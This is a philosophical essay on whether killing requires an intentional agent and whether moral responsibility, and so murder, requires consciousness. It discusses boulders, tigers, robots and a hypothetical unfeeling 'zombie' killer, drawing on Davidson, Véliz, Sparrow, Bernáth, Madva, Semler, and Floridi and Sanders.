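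On Davidson's test, the truck performed no action, because its rolling was not intentional under any description. But the rolling caused the death, so Davidson could still accept that the truck killed the walker, as long as no one takes this to report an action. The driver did park the truck intentionally, so if his parking it there caused the death, he killed the walker without meaning to.

If the driver's killing of the walker and his parking are the same event, the killing was over on Monday, three days before the walker died. Alvarez and Hyman raise this problem for anyone who identifies a killing with a movement of the killer's body. They think that if the driver killed the walker at all, he did it between Monday and Thursday, and that there is no more exact time at which he did it.

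If the driver did everything properly and the brake failed because of a hidden flaw, then by Davidson's test no action caused the death. On the causal account, the truck acted, though no person did. The two sides agree about the slope, the brake and the walker's injuries. They differ over whether the truck acted, which an inquest would not need to decide.

The difference matters more for the robot and the zombie. On the causal account, they kill just as the truck does. To pass Davidson's test, they would need intentions, and whether anything can have intentions without consciousness is a separate question.

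### Too many killers

The best-known objection to the causal account is that it defines killing too broadly. *Causers, Causes, and Doers* (Bianchi 2024) describes a version by the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, in which a businesswoman hires a hitman, who shoots her enemy. Ruben says that they both caused the death but only the hitman killed anyone. If killing were just causing a death, the businesswoman would have killed her enemy too.

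The death also depended on the company that made the gun, and on the Earth, whose gravity acted on the bullet. Defining the killer as the most important cause doesn't help, because which cause is most important depends on who is asking, and who killed a man can't depend on that. For example, a government may blame falling living standards on inflation while the unions blame the government.

In reply, Hyman accepts some of the extra killers. We say that Stalin killed millions, though we know he didn't do it with his own hands. If we insist that the businesswoman didn't "actually" kill her enemy, we mean that she didn't do it in person. This is convincing about the businesswoman, much less so about the gun company, and even less so about the Earth.

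Bianchi instead distinguishes causes from causers. A cause can be anything that stands in the right relation to the death, including an event or a fact. A causer is a thing that produces a change by using a power, as when it cuts, burns or crushes something. To count as doing a particular thing, a causer must bring about the result in the right way. If Eric cooks a meal and Jane eats it, Eric has helped feed Jane, but he hasn't eaten her dinner, because cooking isn't a way of eating.

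It is harder to say what counts as a way of killing, because "kill", unlike "drive", implies very little about the method. The reply is therefore least definite about the verb in dispute. Bianchi admits that ways of killing are harder to specify, and tests the reply on eating partly because questions of responsibility confuse our judgements about killing.

Even so, not everything that leads to a death kills. Bianchi borrows a case from the philosopher George Molnar, in which a tyrant orders the execution of everyone infected with a harmless virus. Infection now leads to death, but the virus kills nobody. So killing means bringing about a death in the right sort of way, as a lethal virus does. This amends the causal account but still doesn't require the killer to have a mind.

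Another objection is that the most basic human actions aren't cases of causing. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré treated "He pushed it" and "He broke it" as simpler than any talk of causes, and thought we understand more distant harms by analogy with them. If so, one might think that a person kills in the basic sense and a boulder only by analogy. Steward (2014), in *Causing Things and Doing Things*, argues that breaking a thing is also a case of causing, provided that a person, and not just an event inside him, can be a cause. In that case, these direct actions give no reason to treat killing by a person as different in kind from killing by a boulder.

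### What usage can settle

How people use "kill" determines what it means. "The boulder killed her" is literally true, and anyone who denies it is proposing a new sense of the word and should say what that sense is for. Hyman thinks we would gain nothing from a new sense, and calls it "absurdly provincial" to confine agency to human beings. Bianchi allows that philosophers have introduced narrower senses of "action" for particular purposes, such as picking out the changes for which we are morally responsible. Bianchi's attitude seems better, because someone who wants to know whom to blame has a reason to want a word for what the poisoner does and the boulder doesn't.

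How people talk is weaker evidence about what the world is like. People still say that the sun rises, and Berkeley was willing to talk like everyone else while denying that bodies do anything. To answer Berkeley, Hyman needs his argument about energy as well as his argument about verbs.

We also can't determine from ordinary usage whether the zombie is a murderer, because nobody has needed a settled way of talking about killers that behave as if they had a plan but feel nothing.

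## The view that only a conscious being can be a moral agent

Someone who agrees that the boulder, the tiger and the robot all kill the woman can still deny that any of them could murder her. A murderer has to be a responsible agent, and many philosophers think that only a conscious being can be one. This claim, the consciousness requirement, makes consciousness necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. The tiger and the two-year-old with the gun are conscious, but neither is a murderer. Under the requirement, anything that feels nothing can't be a responsible agent, however intelligently it behaves, so the zombie kills the woman without murdering her.

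The main arguments that a moral agent must be conscious start from what such an agent has to understand, from what blame and punishment involve, and from what it takes to act for a reason. Some imply that the agent must be able to feel pain, others only that it must be conscious in some way, and one may imply only that it must have beliefs and desires, which a zombie might have.

### Knowing what pain is

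Véliz applies the idea of a zombie to morality. Her "moral zombie" gives to charity, stands up for the vulnerable, betrays its friends and threatens strangers, without guilt at taking a life or joy at saving one. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such a creature. She thinks it is incoherent to suppose that the creature is a moral agent. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, which requires understanding what its acts do to others.
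2. Nobody can understand what it is to inflict pain without some experience of pain.
3. Nothing can value anything unless it can feel, and a being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons.
4. A moral zombie has never felt anything.
5. So a moral zombie cannot act for moral reasons, and is not a moral agent.

If she is right, the top two levels of Moor's scale are the same, because only something that can feel could identify ethical problems and respond to them properly.

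To support the second premise, Véliz imagines a moral zombie standing on someone's foot. The person says it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that it moved for that reason, since it has no idea what hurting is. She doesn't require an agent to have felt the same pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know what pain is like in general.

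This is plausible about stepping on feet, but less so about killing. The leaking heater would have killed the woman painlessly in her sleep. The managers needed to know that she had plans and wanted to wake up in order to see what was wrong with selling it, but it isn't obvious that they needed to know what a burn feels like. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, and nobody thinks they are incapable of murder. They can still feel pleasure and grief, so Véliz can count them as moral agents. But then the knowledge that matters for killing must be of what it is to have a life that can go well or badly. A defender of the view can say that this knowledge also requires experience, though Semler would disagree.

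The third premise comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move us to act morally and that we also need passions. For a machine that feels nothing, Véliz says, "values" could only be items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. If a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and carries it for her, then on Véliz's account her aching arms trigger an instruction but are not a reason for the robot to help.

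But even if a moral agent must have desires, it doesn't follow that it must feel them. A person can want to finish a novel for ten years and feel that want only now and then. Véliz quotes David Shoemaker as saying that without feelings all our options would be "on an equal footing". The zombie's options are not, since it reliably prefers the woman's money to her survival. Véliz would have to say that this preference doesn't count as wanting, because an agent can respond to reasons only if it feels their pull. That may be true, but it is close to the conclusion she is arguing for.

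Much of Véliz's other evidence concerns computer programs and doesn't apply to the zombie. She describes advertising algorithms that find customers for poor-quality colleges by looking for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such a program never considers whether it should prey on them. She also argues that programs follow stand-ins for moral reasons, which sometimes fail. For example, a machine told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Both points are fair about the programs, but a zombie would vaccinate its children and might resign from the college in what looked like disgust. Véliz concedes that it would *appear* to respond to reasons, so only her argument about feeling counts against the zombie.

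Véliz argues that greater intelligence alone would not make the programs moral agents. Her example is psychopaths, who are as intelligent as other people but, in her view, can't appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy. She follows the philosopher Neil Levy in holding that they are not full moral agents. Psychopaths do feel pleasure and pain, so she suggests that moral agency, which she thinks requires sentience, may also require moral emotions such as guilt. Readers who think that a remorseless psychopath can be a murderer will instead conclude that someone can be guilty without being able to feel guilt.

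Groups provide another objection to her view. We say that a company wanted to save money, knew about a leak and did wrong in hiding it, and we can explain what it does by attributing aims and beliefs to it. If that is enough for moral agency, the company that sold the heater is a moral agent that feels nothing. But its managers do feel, and Bernáth (2021) notes in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* that it is natural to think a group can be responsible only because its members are conscious. A critic therefore needs a case with no feeling anywhere in it, which makes the zombie a better test than a company.

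### Blame and punishment

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, asks who would be responsible if a weapon that chose its own targets committed a war crime. One candidate is the weapon. He rejects it on grounds that would apply to anything without feelings:

1. To be morally responsible is to be an appropriate target of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward.
2. Nothing is an appropriate target of punishment unless we can make sense of punishing it.
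3. To punish something is to make it suffer, in a way that could move us as human suffering does.
4. A thing that feels nothing cannot suffer.
5. So a thing that feels nothing cannot be morally responsible.

Sparrow expects an intelligent robot to have states that work like desires, and he considers ways we might frustrate them, such as docking its wages, locking it up, sending shocks through its damage sensors, or destroying it. He thinks none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered. If a victim's relative asked whether we had punished it enough, we could not answer by saying that its gears were short of oil. He adds that if the robot turned out to be innocent, we ought to feel that we had seriously wronged it.

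This argument requires sentience, because a being that saw colours and heard sounds but never minded anything could not be punished. Sparrow sometimes says instead that the machine must express its inner states in a way that convinces us they are real, and must make the same claims on our sympathy as other people do. The zombie would meet that condition, because it would weep in the dock and we would pity it. To exclude the zombie, Sparrow has to insist that the suffering is real as well as convincing.

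The third premise is open to doubt. Sparrow says he is assuming that the most plausible theories of punishment involve suffering. But prison also keeps dangerous people away from others and gives them a motive not to reoffend, and it would have both effects on a zombie. Véliz sides with Sparrow. She calls punishing a robot "mere staging", because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. Zac Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, defends the opposite view with the idea of machine guilt, a state that would play the same role in a machine as guilt does in us. Someone who thinks guilt has to be painful won't accept this state as a substitute.

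Bernáth extends the argument from punishment to blame, which he regards as a mild punishment or something that goes with a readiness to punish. He asks us to imagine blaming a wrongdoer who says that he understands our anger and should have acted differently, promises to do better, and adds that he feels nothing at all. Bernáth thinks we would be baffled and would wonder whether there had been any point in blaming him rather than just telling him what he had done wrong. He thinks that if the man had done something evil, we would stay angry and want him to feel worse. Bernáth concludes that blame is meant to cause painful emotions such as guilt and shame, and that anyone who denies this needs a strong argument.

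The example is convincing about what we want from blame, but less so about whether the man is responsible. The anger that remains is anger at him for what he did. Most people would think worse of a poisoner if they learned that he had felt nothing afterwards, and few would withdraw the accusation.

Bernáth could reply that the poisoner had the capacity for guilt, which the zombie never had. He gives a similar reply to an anonymous reviewer, who objected that on his view the dead would not be responsible for anything they did, since nobody can punish them. Bernáth answers that someone could have punished them while they were alive, and that responsibility requires only that blame be possible in principle. This is reasonable, but it makes the argument harder to understand. If the poisoner felt nothing while he stirred the cup or afterwards, his responsibility depends on a capacity that played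 no part in the crime, and it is unclear why that capacity should matter so much.

Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, offers an explanation based on the work of P. F. Strawson. Strawson thought we should understand responsibility by looking at how people respond to one another's good and ill will. He called these responses, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, reactive attitudes. Madva argues that they are partly made of feelings. A zombie can't feel the sting of blame or resent anyone, so it is not a genuine participant in the practice of holding one another responsible. On this view, being responsible consists in participating in that practice, which is why the capacity for guilt matters.

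Madva supports this with the case of Vera, who behaves exactly like other people but whose moral feelings are reversed. Being blamed feels to her the way being praised feels to others, and vice versa. Madva thinks we would hold her less responsible for her failings and admire her more for her successes. If so, a difference in feeling alone can change how responsible someone is. But Vera is very hard to imagine, as Madva admits, so it's risky to rely much on a judgement about her. People tend to pursue what they like, and Vera would have to spend her life avoiding blame, which she enjoys, and seeking praise, which hurts.

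### Acting for a reason

*Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis 2021) distinguishes the reasons why something behaves as it does from the reasons for which an agent acts. If someone misses a lecture because she overslept, her oversleeping explains her absence, but it was not her reason for staying away. There are also reasons why the boulder fell, such as heavy rain, but no reasons for which it fell.

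Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that a machine never acts for reasons. Bernáth quotes the central passage of their 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, and adds the last step himself:

1. On the two leading accounts of acting for a reason, a being must have a belief, a desire or some similar attitude. On one account it acts from a belief and a desire, and on the other it takes some fact to be a reason.
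2. A machine has no such attitudes, and only produces the responses that its rules determine.
3. So a machine cannot act for a reason, and cannot take a child's suffering as a reason to help.
4. A being that cannot reason morally has no moral obligations, and so cannot be morally responsible.

This argument requires beliefs and desires rather than feeling, and Sparrow had already granted machines something that works like a desire. Many philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and speak in certain ways. Bernáth points out that if they are right, a machine that imitated human behaviour well enough would have beliefs, and the second premise would be false of it. The premise would also be false of the zombie, since it has all our dispositions.

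Bernáth thinks the argument depends on an implicit assumption. To take a child's suffering as a reason, one has to recognise it as a reason and not merely react to it, and he finds this inconceivable without conscious awareness of the suffering. A caring robot could follow every rule of good care without knowing why the rules were good. People know from experience how much indifference hurts, and they can use what they feel to revise the morality they grew up with. Bernáth considers this and the argument from blame the two strongest arguments against responsibility without consciousness, and he uses them to attack the usual case for such responsibility.

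With Bernáth's addition, the argument no longer fails against the zombie, but it becomes much like Véliz's. The weak point in both is the step from "people learn why cruelty is wrong by feeling things" to "nothing could learn it any other way".

Lynne Rudder Baker argued that machines can't act at all. *Machine Intentions* sets out her reasoning: an agent must be able to form intentions, forming them requires an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines lack that perspective. If this is sound, the robot in the hut would fail even Davidson's test for action. The argument's implications for the zombie are less clear, because the zombie says "I" as readily as anyone and can tell its own bank account from the woman's. To rule it out, Baker would need to show that a first-person perspective has to be *felt*, and someone who doubts the consciousness requirement will doubt that too.

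Kenneth Einar Himma sets out in more detail what a moral agent must be able to do. It has to choose its acts freely, and it has to know right from wrong. Himma divides this knowledge into four abilities:

- using concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible"
- grasping basic principles, such as the one against harming people who have done nothing to warrant it
- telling which facts make a principle relevant
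- applying it correctly in clear cases, such as setting fire to someone

Dogs act too, on his account, but only people can deliberate on reasons.

Himma acknowledges that none of these conditions mentions consciousness, but he thinks they all presuppose it. He argues that a moral agent is accountable, and that it makes no sense to praise or punish a being that can't have conscious states such as pride and shame. This repeats the argument from blame, and it requires a moral agent to have more than consciousness, since an animal might feel pain and have no notion of shame. The four abilities by themselves seem to be ones a zombie would have.

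### Consciousness without pleasure or pain

Véliz and Sparrow both make suffering central, but a weaker version of the requirement would ask only for consciousness. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that a being could be autonomous, or self-governing, even if nothing was good or bad for it. He also notes that on some plausible views, autonomy entails phenomenal consciousness. Together, these claims allow for a being that has experiences and governs its own conduct but never enjoys or suffers anything. Mogensen is asking whether such a being would matter morally, not whether it could be guilty. But if it planned and carried out a killing, it would be awkward to excuse it only because it had never been in pain. Anyone who would call it a murderer should therefore require consciousness but not suffering.

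Rousse (2026) argues in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* that accountability requires not only experience but also reflective self-consciousness, which is the ability of an experiencing subject to make up its own mind and to answer for what it thinks and does. A cat that hears a tin opener expects food and is conscious as it does so, but it can't ask itself whether the sound is good evidence that food is coming. We don't hold cats, or the tiger in the hut, to account, because they can't take a view, defend it and give it up when it turns out to be wrong.

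Rousse's conditions for being answerable include following the rules of a practice, keeping one's commitments over time, noticing when they conflict, correcting them and explaining oneself when asked. Rousse allows that language models adjust what they write to the conversation with great sophistication, but doubts that this is the same as withdrawing a claim *because* someone has shown it to be mistaken. Véliz wrote in 2021 that one can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. Chatbots now change their answers when users argue with them, so the disagreement is over whether that counts as being persuaded.

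Almost everything on Rousse's list is something a being does, and the zombie does all of it, at least outwardly. Experience is part of the account mainly because Rousse describes the ability as belonging to an experiencing subject. So the account better explains why the cat isn't responsible than why the zombie isn't.

### A zombie who says sorry

Suppose the zombie plans the killing for weeks. It finds out when the other guests will be away, smothers the woman, buries her behind the hut and tells her friends she left early. When they find the body, it breaks down in tears, gives back the money and says it is deeply sorry.

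If moral agency requires only beliefs, desires and Himma's four abilities, the zombie committed murder. It wanted the money and believed that killing her was the way to get it. It hid the body, so it at least knew that other people would condemn the killing. Véliz could compare it to the psychopath, who on her account can report what others think is wrong but has no moral convictions of his own, and that comparison may be accurate. But a human poisoner also hides the body to avoid getting caught, and we call him a murderer without checking whether he had moral convictions.

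The best support for the consciousness requirement comes from apologies. Levy had argued that zombies can do everything we can do, so responsibility can't depend on phenomenal consciousness. Madva suggests in reply that zombies can't apologise. The example is Zed, an ordinary man who has short spells in which he feels nothing but behaves as usual. During one spell, he tells a close friend, with tears in his eyes, that words can never express how sorry he is. When the friend learns that he felt nothing, she might feel cheated and want to have the conversation again. Madva doubts that Zed apologised at all.

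It seems right that the friend has lost something. But a politician who reads out a statement of regret and feels nothing has still apologised, though insincerely. The killing also came before the apology, so even if the zombie can't truly apologise, it may have done something that calls for an apology.

Madva's view faces a harder case if Zed smothers the woman during one of his spells. Madva distinguishes what it takes to be a responsible agent from what it takes to be responsible for a particular act, and doubts that every blameworthy act requires some particular feeling at the time. So Zed could be a murderer while the zombie could not, even though both carried out the same plan with the same absence of feeling. This isn't absurd, because Zed has spent years grieving, hoping and being hurt, and he could bring what he learned from that into the spell, whereas the zombie has never learned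 it. The argument from understanding can therefore explain why only Zed would be guilty. On the argument from blame, the only difference is that Zed will be able to feel guilty when he recovers.

No further evidence about the zombie would settle the matter. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) says of zombies in general that observation alone can't tell us whether experience is part of being a complete moral agent or only usually accompanies it. Madva admits that both sides end up relying on contested intuitions, and sees no neutral starting point.

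The view has practical consequences. Madva thinks that if we knew for certain that the zombie felt nothing, we should stop resenting it and manage it much as we would a dangerous animal. We might go on blaming it aloud if that kept it under control. Madva expects people would find this change of attitude extremely difficult, and would sooner doubt the scientist who told them it had no feelings.

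## The view that moral agency does not need consciousness

Madva thinks we should manage the zombie like a dangerous animal and that there is no point in accusing it of murder. Philosophers who reject the consciousness requirement think the accusation could be fair. Semler makes the most detailed case for this view. She imagines engineers asking a group of philosophers to help them build a robot that is a moral agent but isn't conscious. A moral agent has to be able to act, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and Semler argues that the robot could do all four.

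Nomy Arpaly, George Sher and others had already argued that people can be responsible for an act without being aware of everything that matters about it. Semler goes further, because the people in those arguments are conscious, while her robot never feels anything. She does require the robot to have access consciousness, which means it must be able to use what it knows in reasoning.

### Belief, desire and intention without feeling

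Experienced drivers brake and steer without noticing every movement, and Semler counts these movements as actions. But a moral agent has to act intentionally. On the standard theory, this means that the right beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does, so the robot needs all three.

Her clearest example is Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country. There is nothing it is like to believe this, and Kaitlyn may not think about it for months, but it is part of why she packs her passport for Zurich. The leading theories of belief fit the example. Representationalists say that a belief is a certain kind of inner representation. Interpretationists say that a being has a belief if attributing it makes sense of how the being behaves, and functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects. None of these definitions includes feeling. This is attractive because two people can share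 the belief that a bridge is unsafe, and both go round it, while one is terrified and the other is bored.

Many philosophers define desire as the state that combines with belief to produce action. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, and she need not feel any longing for it. A rival theory holds that wanting something is partly taking pleasure in getting it or in the prospect of getting it. Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes the pleasure, then the pleasure is an effect of the desire and not part of it. This answer works for the pleasure of getting the marker, but less well for the pleasure of looking forward to it, which comes before the desire is satisfied. Semler's better argument is that Thea wants the marker without feeling either pleasure.

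Intentions are perhaps the easiest of the three to explain without consciousness. Ambre's arm may feel heavy when she raises it, but that feeling isn't her intention to raise it. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as plans, which settle what we are going to do and lead us to look for ways to do it. The zombie that finds out when the other guests will be away seems to have a plan in this sense.

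Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious, though, and John Searle gave a reason to think this matters. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he argued that we always think of a thing under some aspect. A man who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting H2O, though they are the same stuff. Searle held that only the man's conscious point of view, not facts about his neurons or behaviour, can settle which he wants. On this account, an unconscious belief is still a belief because it is the kind of state that could become conscious. Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland is that kind of state. The zombie has no such states, so Searle's account implies that it has no beliefs, even if some of its states affected its behaviour as beliefs would.

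A functionalist can reply that behaviour does distinguish the two desires. If we offer the thirsty man a bottle labelled "H2O", he will leave it on the table, and so will a zombie with the same education. Searle's defenders need pairs of thoughts that would never lead to different behaviour, and it isn't obvious that a feeling would distinguish those either. So Semler has the stronger case, but she can't make it just by listing beliefs that conscious people don't feel.

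Defenders of this view can't settle the dispute by appealing to zombies either, because the two sides disagree about whether a zombie really reasons and intends. *Meta-ethics and AI* argues that a zombie could reason, intend and reflect without experience, so these abilities don't presuppose experience. Searle would answer that a zombie only behaves as if it reasoned and intended.

### Knowing about pain from the outside

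A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. Semler holds that having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in sophisticated ways. For example, someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. To have moral concepts, an agent probably also has to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventions, such as the rule against wearing pyjamas to school.

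Equality and democracy are moral concepts that have little to do with feeling, but pain is a harder case. Semler points out that we think of other people's pain as something they want to stop and that changes how they behave, without using our knowledge of how pain feels. An unfeeling being could know all this, and could know that causing pain is bad. In her view, that is enough to know one's obligations.

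The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees. He imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light coming from whatever she touches. She can say which things are red, but Rodogno thinks she misses some of what sighted people mean by "red", such as its connection with moods. Similarly, someone who never felt moral emotions would miss part of what "wrong" means.

Semler replies with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers disagree about whether she learns anything when she first sees red, but they all assume that she already had the concept of red. The blind woman could likewise find out that blue calms people and why. She could even work out for herself that red might suggest anger, because blood and fire are red.

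This argument is convincing but limited. Mary got her concept of red from people who can see it, and the zombie would likewise have to get its concept of pain from people who can feel it. On a planet with only zombies, the word "pain" would have nothing to refer to. But the woman in the hut can feel pain, and she could have told the zombie a good deal about it.

### Responding to moral reasons

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities, using the example of Aleks, who can take a quick route home and injure a bystander or take a slow one and injure nobody. Aleks has to notice that someone would be injured, treat the injury as a reason against the quick route, and let that reason guide him, so that he would choose differently if the facts were different. Someone can have one of these abilities and lack another, as when a man knows that causing pain counts against an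 action but is bad at reading faces.

None of this seems to require feeling. We learn that people are in pain by seeing or hearing them, but also by being told, and a robot might learn it from their brain activity. Semler thinks it matters whether the agent gets the information, not how. Suppose an unfeeling agent believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right, and helps. Semler says it has acted for a moral reason, which is hard to deny once we grant that it can believe and want things.

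Véliz objects that a moral agent must feel moved by its reasons. Semler replies that people often do the right thing despite feelings to the contrary, and use reasoning to correct those feelings. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that armed robots might behave more ethically than soldiers, because they would not be frightened or frustrated. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raise a different objection, that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules for a machine to follow. Semler answers that this is an objection to one way of programming machines, and that an unfeeling agent might deliberate without such rules, as people do.

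Semler argues that an agent without feelings could still care enough to act. If only pleasant or unpleasant feelings could move us, she says, every good deed would be done for the sake of one's own pleasure, and most philosophers reject that view of human motives. But feelings might move us even when pleasure isn't our goal. A mother who runs into the road after her child isn't seeking pleasure, yet felt fear for the child may be what moves her. Semler is more convincing when she says that desires can motivate, and that an unfeeling agent can want other people to be well off. She adds that it might have more desires of this kind than selfish ones, because it would get no enjoyment from satisfying the selfish ones, though the zombie in the hut didn't turn out that way.

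### Understanding, empathy and psychopaths

A person could follow a moral rulebook for every decision and understand nothing. Semler compares this with Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following instructions. She therefore makes understanding a separate requirement, using the philosopher Alison Hills's account of it. To understand why an act is wrong, a person must be able to follow an explanation of why it is wrong and give one in their own words. They must also be able to work out from the reasons that the act is wrong, find the reasons when told that it is wrong, and do both in similar cases. Someone who understands why it was wrong to sell the leaking heater can see that the same reason applies to a car with faulty brakes. These are all abilities to reason, and Semler thinks none of them requires feeling.

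Many people would say that such an agent still lacks empathy. Elisa Aaltola distinguishes cognitive empathy, which is representing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it with them. She relies on research by Adam Smith (a present-day psychologist), according to which psychopaths have plenty of cognitive empathy and little affective empathy, while autistic people have the reverse. Aaltola concludes that a moral agent needs affective empathy. Jeanette Kennett had earlier argued nearly the opposite, that moral agency doesn't depend on empathy, because autistic people lack it and still make moral judgements. The two disagree about whether autistic people lack empathy at all, which is awkward for both arguments.

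Semler thinks the case of psychopaths proves little, because their behavior has other explanations. They may understand morality well but choose to ignore it or lack the motivation to act on it, in which case they are moral agents, but bad ones. If they are not moral agents, the cause may be their many problems with governing their conduct rationally rather than a lack of empathy.

This seems a fair answer to Aaltola, but it also means that psychopaths give Semler's argument little support. Psychopaths feel pleasure, pain and anger, so at most they could show that a moral agent can lack one sort of feeling. To show that a moral agent can lack all feeling, we would need an agent with excellent cognitive empathy and no conscious experience, and as Semler says, there are none to study.

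### Whether a little experience is needed

Véliz asks only that a moral agent have some general experience of pleasure and pain. Semler offers two arguments against even this modest requirement.

The first is that a small amount of experience doesn't explain what we understand. Mel has been sad now and then, but a friend with severe depression would be right to object if Mel claimed on that basis to know what depression is like. If Mel does understand how much depression matters, she must have learned it some other way. The second is that we understand the importance of many experiences that we have never had and can't imagine. A man who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters. Semler points out that we have no idea what it is like to be an octopus, but we still understand why it is wrong to make one suffer. She borrows a remark from Lidal Dror, who was writing about oppression,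 that what matters is that someone was hurt, and perhaps how badly, not exactly what the hurt feels like.

These examples show that we can understand a great deal without sharing the experience, but Véliz could accept all of them. We may be unable to imagine the octopus's suffering, but we think of it as suffering, and we know from our own case what kind of thing suffering is. The example of Mel shows that a little experience isn't enough to understand depression, but it doesn't follow that having no experience at all would do just as well.

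Semler also asks what the small amount of experience is supposed to add. Her opponents would have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough to understand wrongness, and why having felt pain should help us understand the rest of morality. They could answer the first part by saying that someone who has felt pain knows *why* it is bad, whereas the zombie has to take other people's word for it. If we keep asking the zombie why it shouldn't burn someone, it will eventually say "because it hurts", as we would, but it will be repeating something it has heard. This does seem to be a gap in its understanding, though it is less clear that the gap would excuse the zombie for burning someone. It knew that burning hurts, that people dread being hurt and that it had no right to hurt them, and we would expect that to be enough to make it stop.

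The second part is harder to answer, particularly for a painless killing like the one the leaking heater would have caused.

### The burden of proof

Semler calls her claim about understanding speculative to some extent, and suggests that readers who are not convinced can take her to have shifted the burden of proof. Her opponents would then have to explain either why an unfeeling being doesn't properly have the four capacities, or which other capacity a moral agent needs. If they say that only conscious intentional actions count, they would have to explain why, and they might also have to excuse people for everything they do without thinking about it.

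Bernáth puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies that blame and moral reasoning depend on feeling. He and Semler can't both be right about who bears that burden, but it probably doesn't matter much which of them is.

Semler makes a more important concession when she says that her argument won't persuade people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place, as Strawson's does. She has made a good case that responsibility doesn't require feeling if being responsible means being able to recognise moral reasons and act on them, though some doubt remains about understanding. But if it means taking part in exchanges of resentment, guilt and forgiveness, the four capacities are not enough, and she has given Strawson's followers no reason to change their minds.

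### Moral agents without minds

A quicker way to reach a similar conclusion is to make moral agency easier to have. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue for what they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it meets three conditions:

- It is interactive, meaning that it responds to its surroundings by changing its state.
- It is autonomous, meaning that it can also change its state without anything prompting it.
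- It is adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its state changes, as it does when it learns.

Whether something meets these conditions depends on what they call the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features we are looking at. One of their examples is a device that Donald Michie built in the early 1960s out of matchboxes and coloured beads to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position, and the operator picks a bead at random from it to choose the device's next move. After each game, the operator adds beads for moves that led to a win or draw and removes beads for moves that led to a loss. Anyone who watches a long series of games sees the device improve until it never loses, so at that level it is adaptable. It isn't an agent at the level of someone who looks into the boxes, because they see a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads.

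For Floridi and Sanders, any agent that can cause moral good or evil is a moral agent. They describe two agents in a hospital, H and W, who both respond to what happens on the ward and learn from experience. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine, but we can't tell which from the description. They call an agent good if it always stays within some agreed limit, such as a maximum number of wrongly blocked messages for an email filter, and evil if it ever exceeds that limit.

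On this definition, the tiger in the hut is a moral agent, because it responds, acts unprompted and learns, and it can cause harm. The robot is one too if it learns. But Floridi and Sanders separate being a moral agent from being responsible. We may identify the machine as the source of an evil, and repair, isolate or delete it, without supposing that it deserves blame. So they don't really disagree with Véliz and Sparrow about who could be a murderer. They use "moral agent" to mean something Véliz and Sparrow never denied a machine could be. Semler calls accounts like this one highly revisionary, and keeps to the stricter definition so that her conclusion will apply to responsibility.

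Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, goes further than Floridi and Sanders. He defines moral agency by how a thing functions, and claims that a machine might one day be responsible for something that no human was responsible for, whether or not anyone could punish the machine. One of his reasons is that we can never observe the inner states of others, human or artificial, so we shouldn't make them a condition of moral agency. This is a good reason to be cautious when we judge particular cases, but we can't observe a defendant's intentions either, and we still think they matter.

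### The Extension Argument

Bernáth noticed that most philosophers who think unconscious machines could be fully responsible argue in more or less the same way. He calls their reasoning the Extension Argument, and finds complete versions of it in the work of Daniel Dennett and the legal theorist Jaap Hage. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There is no underlying difference between adult human beings and highly developed unconscious machines that matters for moral responsibility.
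2. If there is no such difference, we should hold people and machines responsible when doing so has good results overall, and not otherwise.
3. It could turn out that holding unconscious machines responsible has good results overall.
4. If holding beings of some kind responsible has good results overall, then they are responsible.
5. So it could turn out that unconscious machines are morally responsible.

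Hage supports the first premise with physics. As far as we know, physical events have only physical causes, so when someone pulls a trigger, brain states explain the movement and feelings as such add nothing. If feelings make no difference to what we do, Hage doesn't see why they should decide who is responsible for it. Dennett supplies the reasoning behind the second and fourth premises. He thinks it is useful to hold people responsible, even "somewhat arbitrarily", because people who expect to be held responsible take fewer risks that could harm others. He doubts that anyone would care about a kind of responsibility with no such social use. Hage adds that if a program could take into account that it might be held responsible for its decisions, it would make sense to hold it responsible.

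Bernáth's main objection is that these premises undermine each other. To defend the first, one has to say that science has discredited the deep and widely shared moral conviction that consciousness matters for responsibility. But the second and fourth premises are also moral convictions, and people dispute them far more. If we can't trust the first conviction, it is unclear why we should trust the other two.

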